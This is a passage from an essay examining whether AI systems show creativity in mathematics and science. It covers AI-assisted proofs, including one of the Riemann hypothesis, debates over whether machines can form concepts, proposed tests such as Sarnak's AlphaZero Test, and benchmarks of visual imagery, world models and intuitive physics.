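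Three hours is far too short to find these proofs by blind guessing. A typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible pairs of tokens. A text of 20 million tokens can contain at most 0.2% of them, so the model couldn't even try every two-token phrase, and some of the proofs are more than 60 pages long. Generating attempts until the proof checker accepts one also can't explain the 58% of results that came without a complete Lean proof.

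If OpenAI used as much computing on a typical failure as on a typical success, each solved problem took about 32 hours of computing, including failures, and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very little for a problem that specialists may have worked on for years.

The failure rate also reflects the list of problems as much as the model. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI hasn't explained how it selects problems. Without that information, nobody can tell whether 9% is high or low.

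Emerald Book is right that the model searches. During its three hours it presumably tries approaches and abandons most of them, as mathematicians do. But Balázs thought it was hard to search through possible theorems without a sense of beauty, and the model found proofs in a few hours each. Either it has something that serves the same purpose, or a sense of beauty matters less for solving a problem than for thinking of one worth solving.

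### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, as about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams thinks that is probably more than people had ever written in the language. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day, using several different checking programs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the checks also covered the statement of the hypothesis, so the proof doesn't depend on a changed definition or a loophole in the software.

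*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the letter that accompanied the proof, in which Alpöge describes which parts were his. He had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas, an approach that had already succeeded in a simplified "toy" problem, and he guided them to the right situation for applying it to the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

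The proof in his main example derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about an easier analogue of the hypothesis, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there can be at most ten points.

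Differentiation reveals repeated zeros. For example, (*t* − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was hard to see what could replace the repetitions in the original problem. A chain of constructions called theta lifts did so, with each link replacing one repetition. Claude suggested using √*X* links when the sum over primes runs up to *X*, which is 1,000 links when *X* is a million.

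Alpöge expects this suggestion to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and writes that there were tens like it. He adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" He is describing an answer that an expert hadn't thought of but could see at once was right, which is much closer to a good intuition than to the output of a long search. But Claude may have considered other lengths first, and Alpöge doesn't say whether it did.

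Alpöge's intuition was important too. His timeline begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's new results, which he recognised as Stepanov's argument without the repetitions, and ends on 16 November with the proof. OpenAI's model produced the result, Alpöge saw a possible use for it, and another company's model supplied many of the steps that made the idea work. By the end, Alpöge was working in a part of number theory where he admits to having little mastery.

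This is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But mathematicians care a lot about credit, and Alpöge gave away a share of the credit for the most famous theorem of his lifetime. If his account is accurate, people mostly directed the work and the machine supplied decisive ideas. That wouldn't fit the search view, though the machine didn't work alone.

Other mathematicians can't yet say what is new in the proof, which Williams blames on its length, breadth and rough state. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. The shorter version should make it much easier to see how much of the original was insight rather than brute labour.

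### An algorithm and a record

Three days after the Riemann announcement, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a problem about minimum spanning trees that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, such as cables between towns. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

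This is unusually good evidence about who had the ideas, because the three authors could have claimed much more credit and few people would have known. The result is also a general method that has to work on every network, so nobody could have found it by testing candidates against a list of examples.

Some searches for elliptic curves are closer to what the search view predicts. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution to this equation is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, where *x* = 129/100, and repeating such steps produces every solution in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to produce the rest in this way, so this curve has rank 1, and a curve of rank 32 needs 32 of them.

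Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so AI helped to extend an idea that came from a person. Quanta Magazine covered the results in November under the headline *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Whether ranks have an upper limit is still an open theoretical question.

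The searches were still very productive. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and it took until 2024 to raise that record by one. The searches raised it by three more in four months. When a good human method already exists, using it more intensively may be the quickest way to set a record, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AI could have invented a better method.

### Proofs and counterexamples

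If machines were mainly good at search, they would probably find more counterexamples than proofs, because a counterexample only has to pass a test. The Next Web described the successes it covered earlier in 2026 in those terms. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what made those problems different.

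That changed with the October release. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Most of the others are general arguments that prove or disprove a statement about every case.

A company's own release may still be a biased sample, so a count that starts from a list of open problems is more useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

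djbinder then compared the kinds of result among the top 300 problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, and a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. If anything, then, machines relied on counterexamples slightly less than people did.

The ranking makes it harder to pick problems that happen to suit a machine, but it measures attention rather than difficulty or depth. Famous problems also tend to have a large literature of partial results, which may give a model that has read all of it an advantage it wouldn't have on obscure problems. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* instead measured the rate at which people and machines solved problems on older lists, such as the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. It called this measure crude, and concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated but that the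 acceleration was hard to benchmark.

The count also gives a human baseline for OpenAI's failure rate. Before 2026, the whole profession was resolving fewer than one of these 100 problems a year. Emerald Book's reasoning would make mathematicians brute-force guessers too, since they also rarely succeeded.

### How original were the ideas?

Experts agree more about the strength of the results than about their originality. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, had thought of the October result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

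Yet it seems a result can be astonishing without containing a very surprising idea. When Leech and colleagues rated the same proof for originality, they quoted the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark. The proof does contain a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible.

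The model's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem shows more independence. The problem is whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution. In 1970 mathematicians showed that no algorithm can if the solutions have to be whole numbers. The natural way to extend this result to fractions was to find a formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions and then reuse the old proof, but nobody could find a suitable one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

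Roman Sauer's response in Proofs and Prompts supports both sides of the argument. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. The trick, and two papers built on it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human had invented the technique, but Sauer was still stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

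Emerald Book would count this as recombination. It compares AI to someone who guesses the last 5% of a bridge after mathematicians have built the other 95%. That may be true of some of the 372 results, especially the special cases, but it doesn't fit the zeta function result, where decades of human work had excluded only a sliver of the strip and the model excluded a quarter.

Human proofs also recombine known techniques. Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Making such a connection is combinational creativity, the kind Boden thought hardest for computers.

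A model with 1,000 techniques to draw on can choose three of them in about 166 million ways. Trying each combination for three hours would take a single agent about 57,000 years. A model that finds a working combination in three hours can't have tried them all, so it must be quite good at sensing which techniques belong together.

The model's broad knowledge gives it an advantage that has little to do with imagination. No person has read across the whole of mathematics, so a connection that looks inspired to a specialist may be fairly easy for a system with equal command of both fields to find. Sauer knew his trick better than anyone, but may never have thought about those two problems. This breadth could explain many of the October results even if the model has no more insight than a mathematician.

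One way to test an idea's originality is to see whether it helps with other problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers once they understood them. There are early signs of this. Four other papers in the release cite the proof about the zeta function, and Alpöge says his work on the Riemann hypothesis began with another of OpenAI's October results.

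People still chose almost all the questions. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems that mathematicians had already posed, Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge had planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student.

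## Can machines form new concepts and theories?

People chose most of the problems that machines solved in 2026 and invented the concepts those problems depend on. For example, somebody had to define the zeta function before anyone could ask where its zeros lie. A defender of the search view can therefore accept every proof of 2026 and still hold that machines answer questions while people create the concepts needed to ask them. On that view, people would still be responsible for most of what Boden called transformational creativity.

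### An oracle without definitions

Jacob Tsimerman described this division of labour in a post on X two months before he won a Fields Medal in July 2026. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) discusses the post. Tsimerman imagined an oracle that could settle any mathematical statement but would make no definitions. With it, a mathematician could learn at once whether a conjecture about prime numbers was true, but only after somebody had thought of prime numbers.

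Tsimerman worried more about whether people would still want to do mathematics than about whether there would be any left for them to do. He wrote that month, in a passage quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that many mathematicians mainly enjoy solving problems and might give up mathematics if they lost that pleasure.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) describes a machine that the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999. The machine, PYTHIAGORA, immediately answers "true" or "false" to any properly stated problem but gives no proofs. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought giving up proofs would be a great loss, because a proof also contains methods, constructions and links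 to other problems. That is why mathematicians look for new proofs of known theorems. Current AI systems supply proofs as well as verdicts, so people can learn methods from the proofs.

Tsimerman doesn't expect machines to stay within his oracle's limits. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he ended a lecture in July by predicting that AI would soon be far better than people at mathematics, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. On the day he received his medal, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. That gives him an interest in the prediction, though he may have joined because he believed it.

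### From the first proof to the right one

Mathematicians often distinguish problem solving from theory building, which means developing new structures and techniques. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, considers theory building at least as important, and argues that even solving a problem involves much more than finding a proof. In his account, a result goes through five stages:

1. Somebody finds a proof.
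2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, a process that Tao calls canonicalization.

In the last stage, mathematicians restate the result at its natural level of generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". This stage is the slowest because it requires broad agreement. Tao considers it the most valuable of the five and the least suited to AI.

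He also warns that AI could make the third stage worse by writing too smoothly. A human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. A polished text that makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones may be hard to learn from, even if it is pleasant to read.

AI has benefited from the fifth stage. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports Tao's view that AI succeeds in mathematics largely because people have spent centuries building canonical definitions. This explains well how the models learned, but it doesn't show that they will always need people to supply the definitions. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero then did better without them.

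### Understanding as the product

William Thurston, a Fields medallist known for his work in geometry, thought the point of mathematics was understanding, not theorems. "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," he wrote in a passage Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Collas (2026) recalls that Thurston compared measuring progress by the number of theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

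The mathematician David Bessis gives an example from his own work. Theorem 0.5 in one of his preprints was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him prove a classical conjecture. The proof made his reputation, but he considers the definition the better piece of mathematics.

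Bessis argues that it made sense for mathematicians to reward theorems because solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that somebody had found a new concept. He thinks AI has broken this link. A concept from one field may solve a problem in another without anybody having noticed, and a system trained on the whole literature is uniquely placed to find such connections. Bessis calls these unnoticed connections the Overhang. He expects it to be gigantic, since a mathematician typically reads less than 0.1% of the literature in a career. AI could therefore become the best problem solver long before it is any good at building concepts.

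This plausibly explains many results of 2026. If machines only connect existing concepts, new results should become harder for them to find unless people keep adding concepts. Half a year is too short to show such a slowdown, especially if the Overhang is as large as Bessis thinks. His essay also shows how hard this field has been to predict. In April 2026 he described a "nuclear scenario", in which an AI company would produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. He didn't expect exactly that to happen, but the actual proof arrived after seven months and was more than eight times as long.

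In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) draws a related distinction between two models of mathematical progress. In the checklist model, progress mainly means proving the items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. The count of 32 resolved problems among the 100 most discussed measures progress in this sense. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended and never finished, and its direction depends for now on what people want, experience and consider worthwhile.

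The second model makes it hard for machines to advance mathematics alone, but partly by definition. If progress means human understanding, a machine that understood everything and explained nothing would have made no progress, but that wouldn't show that it lacked concepts. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) accepts that machines may become very good at proposing definitions, but argues that a community of people must decide which ones to teach and build on. The same is true of definitions that people propose, so the argument doesn't count against machines' ability to invent concepts. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), one of the two speakers goes further, granting that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI could solve together, but still arguing that society will want expert mathematicians.

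Bessis expects machines eventually to surpass people in every kind of mathematical creativity, including the ability to form concepts, but he denies that current trends lead straight there.

### How people find good definitions

The case for the view that machines can match people is that people also find definitions by trial and judge them by what can be proved with them. For example, mathematicians exclude 1 from the prime numbers because this keeps a theorem simple: every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way. If 1 were prime, 6 could be written as 2 × 3, but also as 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3.

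Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who cares about definitions more than anything else in mathematics, says in remarks quoted by Bessis that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. He says mathematicians have to find problems where progress depends on isolating a new concept. Tsimerman's work followed this pattern. In 2018 he and two colleagues proved a conjecture that Philip Griffiths had made in the 1970s, and in doing so developed o-minimal GAGA, a framework that Quanta Magazine describes as a new way to show that certain spaces have hidden algebraic structure. If theories grow out of hard problems, machines that work on such problems have a chance to find new ones.

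A machine could score definitions by how many lines they save across a set of proofs, and search for the ones that save the most. Suppose the same 40-line argument appears in 50 proofs, for a total of 2,000 lines. If a definition and a lemma that capture the argument take 60 lines, and each proof then needs only one line to refer to them, the total falls to 110 lines.

Such a score is a much weaker check than Lean, because it rewards convenient abbreviations as well as ideas. It also can't measure how much a definition will help with problems nobody has posed yet, and finding that out may take decades. So machines can search for concepts, but they get slower and less reliable feedback than they do when searching for proofs.

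Machines also need concepts for their own use. In a chain of 20 definitions, each using the previous one twice, writing out the last definition in full would mean writing the original term 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times. Bessis argues that all mathematics, human or superhuman, must use definitions in this way to keep the complexity of proofs under control. An oracle that could settle the hardest statements would therefore probably make definitions internally, even if they never appeared in its output.

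### Has a machine introduced a concept that others use?

Early in 2026, AI systems showed little sign of forming new concepts or theories. In February, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had collectively solved six to eight of them. But he noticed that the human authors often developed useful new objects and terms along the way, "while the models usually just plow ahead".

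Machines can write definitions, but a concept matters when it helps people think about other problems. A passage that Gamburd reprints from OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations defines "breakdownStatement", which is simply a name for the claim that the next lines prove.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a project in which AI has come closer to this. Williamson and his colleagues studied a network of all the orders in which *n* objects can stand in a row, where two orders are linked if swapping one pair of objects turns one into the other. They wanted to find the largest hypercube in this network (a hypercube extends the square and the cube to more dimensions). One easy method is to divide the objects into pairs and let each pair either swap or stay as it is, which gives a hypercube of *n*/2 dimensions.

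The team scored programs by the size of the hypercubes they produced for values of *n* from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than anything the team had seen and seemed to work for every *n*, but nobody understood why. After several days of "decompiling" the program, the mathematicians recognised and explained the structure AlphaEvolve had found, a natural construction whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

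In an older case, too, people developed a concept from a pattern that computers had made visible. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, He (2026) recounts feeding data about geometric spaces to a neural network in 2017 and being surprised by how accurately it guessed their properties. He later studied large collections of elliptic curves with three colleagues. For each prime *p*, they took the difference between *p* + 1 and the number of solutions, counting only remainders after division by *p*. Averaged over many curves of the same rank, this difference rises and falls in waves as *p* grows. The team named the waves murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks, and other mathematicians have since written a series of papers about them.

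The results of late 2026 offer stronger candidates. OpenAI's proof about the zeta function contained a new sieve, and Claude suggested the length of the chain of theta lifts needed for the Riemann proof. These are new methods or parts of methods, and the sieve at least might be useful elsewhere. But no machine-made concept has yet become a standard object of study the way Scholze's perfectoid spaces have. Jiang and colleagues still list generating conjectures and concepts as a priority for future research.

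Finding such a concept so soon would be surprising, though, because Tao's fourth and fifth stages usually take years. Still, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that algorithms already sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with very little human help.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

Tsimerman once asked Peter Sarnak, his former doctoral supervisor, what an AI would have to do before Sarnak took it seriously. Sarnak's answer is the AlphaZero Test, which he first presented in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games. Sarnak would similarly give a theorem-proving system no outside data or theory and ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true.

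The conjecture is about an infinite product:

*q* × (1 − *q*)<sup>24</sup> × (1 − *q*²)<sup>24</sup> × (1 − *q*³)<sup>24</sup> × …

Multiplying it out gives *q* − 24*q*² + 252*q*³ − 1,472*q*⁴ + 4,830*q*⁵ and so on. Mathematicians write τ(*n*) for the number in front of *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, so τ(2) is −24 and τ(5) is 4,830. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime *p*, τ(*p*) lies between −2*p*<sup>11/2</sup> and 2*p*<sup>11/2</sup>. When *p* is 5, these limits are about −13,975 and 13,975.

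A computer can check the conjecture for many primes, but no number of checks would prove it. Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974, using a vast theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed to study equations through geometry. Nothing in the product above suggests that a proof would need such a theory.

Sarnak predicts that a machine will fail his test, and will fail in the same way on most theorems whose known proofs depend on abstract theories. He expects machines instead to extend human theories, much as Stockfish extended human chess knowledge. Gamburd considers OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof an extension of this kind, because the agents started from people's published work. The Riemann proof is another, since Claude and Alpöge used Stepanov's argument and theta lifts.

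A machine that passed would be very strong evidence for the matching view. It would have had to create something that serves the same purpose as Grothendieck's theory, because blind search could never reach a proof that deep. Sarnak adds that people might then know the conjecture was true without understanding why. They could still examine how the proof was organised. A few ideas recurring thousands of times would look like a theory, unlike millions of separate cases.

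Failure would show much less, because no person has passed this test either. Ramanujan couldn't prove his own conjecture, and Deligne, who proved it, built on decades of other people's work. A machine as good as any mathematician who ever lived would probably fail if it had to work alone from nothing. AlphaZero could learn from the result of every practice game of chess, but a prover working alone would have to invent its own practice problems, with no guarantee that any of them would lead towards the right theory.

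Timothy Gowers has proposed a standard that people sometimes meet. According to Gamburd, Gowers wants to see machines prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but seem beautiful and natural in hindsight. Alpöge's reaction to Claude's suggestion about theta lifts was that it could hardly have been anything else, which is an early sign that a machine may have met this standard. Other mathematicians will have to fully understand the proof before they can confirm this.

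### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis has suggested a similar test for physics. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. This is fairer than Sarnak's test because the system could use all the theory available at the time.

Much of the groundwork for general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. But nobody yet had the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or the equations that describe it.

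These facts would also have let the system check its theories. A new theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, and it ought to account for Mercury's orbit. Einstein needed several attempts. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry in 1912, but their 1913 theory gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury. It took Einstein two more years to find equations that gave 43. He formed a radically new concept, but he also tried candidate theories and rejected one that failed.

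Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on the past can't reason its way to a theory that breaks with it. A system that passed the test would refute that argument, but only if it chose its own best theory. If it wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out general relativity, the judgement would come from the physicist's hindsight.

A failure wouldn't show that the system was worse than people, since nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too. David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of the time, came close in 1915, but only after Einstein had lectured to him and his colleagues on the problem.

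#### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have started to build the kind of model that Hassabis's test requires, one trained only on texts written before a cut-off year. It has far less training data than current language models, so it could fail the test for that reason rather than because it lacks imagination.

An apparent success would also be hard to interpret. A model that produces many vague answers will sometimes produce one that resembles a famous discovery, and a reader who knows the discovery will notice the resemblance.

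Later knowledge can also leak into the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a reprint of an old work may have a modern introduction. Developers can filter out many such passages, but a single missed page about curved spacetime could spoil a test of whether a model can arrive at general relativity on its own.

Removing every such page still wouldn't be enough, because the person who writes the questions knows the answer. Nobody in 1911 could be sure that Mercury's orbit mattered more than dozens of other unexplained observations, so if the researchers point the model to Mercury, they have already done part of Einstein's work.

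## Can machines picture and simulate what they have not seen?

*MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) opens by quoting Einstein, who said that he didn't think in words and described the elements of his thought as "certain signs and more or less clear images". Picturing a scene and simulating what would happen are more ordinary forms of imagination than inventing a theory, and they are easier to test because there is usually a right answer.

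### Picturing from a description

If you imagine rotating a capital D 90 degrees to the left and then attaching a capital J to the bottom centre, the result looks like an umbrella. The psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published puzzles of this kind in 1989. The instructions don't mention an umbrella, so many researchers thought that people could solve such puzzles only by forming a mental picture and looking at it.

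In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 such puzzles to language models and 100 people. McCarty and Morales wrote 48 of the puzzles themselves, so that these couldn't have been in the models' training data. Each person listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and wasn't allowed to draw. Some puzzles have several reasonable answers. Three letter o's above a v could be balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. Another 376 people therefore rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the result, from 1 to 5, and McCarty and Morales averaged these ratings with their own.

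| Who solved the puzzles | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing a picture at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly did better than people, but o3's lead was not significant after McCarty and Morales corrected for multiple comparisons. The models had an advantage because they could write out their reasoning, while the people had to keep everything in their heads. GPT-5 did much worse than people when it could write very little.

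The models probably solved the puzzles through language, since drawing lowered o3's score. Whether that counts as imagery depends partly on how people solve the puzzles, because a definition of imagination that requires mental pictures would also exclude some people who solve them. Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, which means they report no mental pictures, yet they do almost as well as others on imagery tasks and often describe using verbal strategies. Of the 100 participants, the one who reported no imagery at all had the fifth-highest score.

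McCarty and Morales also discuss the difference between imagining what objects look like and imagining how their parts are arranged. The models may do only the second, which is enough to recognise the umbrella.

### Puzzles that start from a picture

Zeller and colleagues gave models a harder test, with five kinds of visual puzzle. In one, a sheet of paper is folded and punched, and the player works out where the holes will be when it is unfolded. In another, called Rush Hour, the player moves parked cars to let a red car out. The cars stand at odd angles, off any grid, so the layout is hard to describe briefly. Each kind of puzzle has five levels, and the hardest takes at least five steps.

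At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance. People solved more than 60% of the hardest Rush Hour puzzles, though Zeller and colleagues tested only five people, all PhD students, two of whom had co-written the study. Gemini 3, the best model, did about as well as people would have done with five to ten seconds per puzzle.

The same models could solve Rush Hour when they received the exact size, angle and position of every car as text. With the text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 matched the people who had seen the pictures, though people would find the text version extremely tedious. So the models could simulate the moves, but they couldn't form a precise enough representation from the picture and keep it accurate. Drawing the intermediate steps didn't help, and on some puzzles the models still failed when the researchers supplied correct drawings. All these models date from 2025,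 so newer ones may do better.

Assembling a picture from instructions is also easier than having an idea for one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, asked 14 language models to plan images for 400 tasks. They found that a useful plan could still be a visual cliché.

### Learning a simulator

To simulate events, a machine needs a way to predict what will follow from what. AI researchers call a learned simulator of this kind a world model. A typical system builds and uses one as follows:

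1. It turns what it observes into a list of numbers, *s*, that represents the present state.
2. It takes an action, *a*, and a neural network predicts the next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*). Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the prediction and what happened.
3. Once the network predicts well, the system feeds each predicted state back in with another action. This lets it run many steps ahead without doing anything.
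4. It compares the imagined outcomes, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

A robot could use this method to decide how hard to push a cup. It might simulate a gentle push that leaves the cup short, a firm one that puts it in the right place, and a hard one that knocks it off the table. It could then choose the firm push without first trying all three on a real cup.

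AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it didn't have to learn a simulator. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned one from play. MuZero reached AlphaZero's level in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari games. DeepMind trained it to predict only what mattered for play: the score, the promising moves and the likely result. Its imagined states therefore didn't have to look like a board, much as a person with aphantasia may work out an arrangement without picturing it.

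Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned a world model that predicted how a game would continue, then practiced in imagined sequences, usually 15 steps long. The 2023 version learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. Collecting one takes thousands of actions, so Dreamer also had to learn to estimate how well things would go after the imagined sequence ended.

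More recent world models produce scenes that people can explore. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a landscape from a written description and redraws it 24 times a second as the user moves. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 can depict places that have never existed, so it meets the definition of picturing what is not present. However, events in a realistic-looking scene may not unfold as they would in the real world.

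Small mistakes add up when a system simulates many steps. Suppose that each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and that one wrong step spoils the rest. The chance that all *n* steps are right is then 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 15 | 86% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

This assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Real errors can be worse, because one wrong prediction may take the simulation into situations that were not in the network's training data. Some errors are harmless, since a wrong shadow rarely changes what a robot should do. Observing the world again removes the accumulated error, so the system in step 4 plans again after each action.

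### What infants expect of objects

Psychologists measure how long infants look at a scene to learn what they expected to happen, since infants can't tell them. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes this method, called violation of expectation. An infant sees two similar scenes, for example one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and one in which it never comes out. If infants look longer at the second, psychologists infer that it surprised them because they expected the ball to go on existing.

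Researchers can test a video model in the same way by using its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The model should make larger errors on the impossible video of each pair. V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, does fairly well on IntPhys, an early test of this kind. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports that it scores 84% or 87%, depending on the exact method, compared with 50% for guessing.

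The makers of *IntPhys 2* (2025) used more realistic scenes, with moving cameras and more complicated ways for objects to be hidden. They tested four principles:

- Objects continue to exist when they are out of sight.
- Objects don't change their shape or colour for no reason.
- Objects move along continuous paths.
- Solid objects don't pass through each other.

Most models scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect.

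A model might contain knowledge that its prediction errors don't reveal, so two later studies looked for it with probes. A probe is a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used probes on several video models, including ones that generate video, and got between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) got about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA 2. Probes of the same model identified which of four visual styles a clip had with about 98% accuracy. The tasks are too different to compare the 58% and 98% directly, but the 98% shows that the probes could read information from the network.

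The large drop between the two versions of IntPhys suggests that V-JEPA 2 learned regularities that hold in simple scenes rather than a general expectation about objects. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) gives more encouraging examples, in which a model predicts that a heavy object will push a light one along but that a light object will come to rest against a heavy one. The scenes were selected, though, and according to the study, a rigorous test of whether the model understands mass would need a richer way of interacting with the model.

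### Working out an unfamiliar game

Machines have made much faster progress at simulating worlds with exact rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve every game.

Language models at first failed almost completely. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. The models often learned correctly what a single action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

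By July, a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it could write a program that modeled a game, test the program for mistakes and then use it to plan.

In September, GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore came from limited memory.

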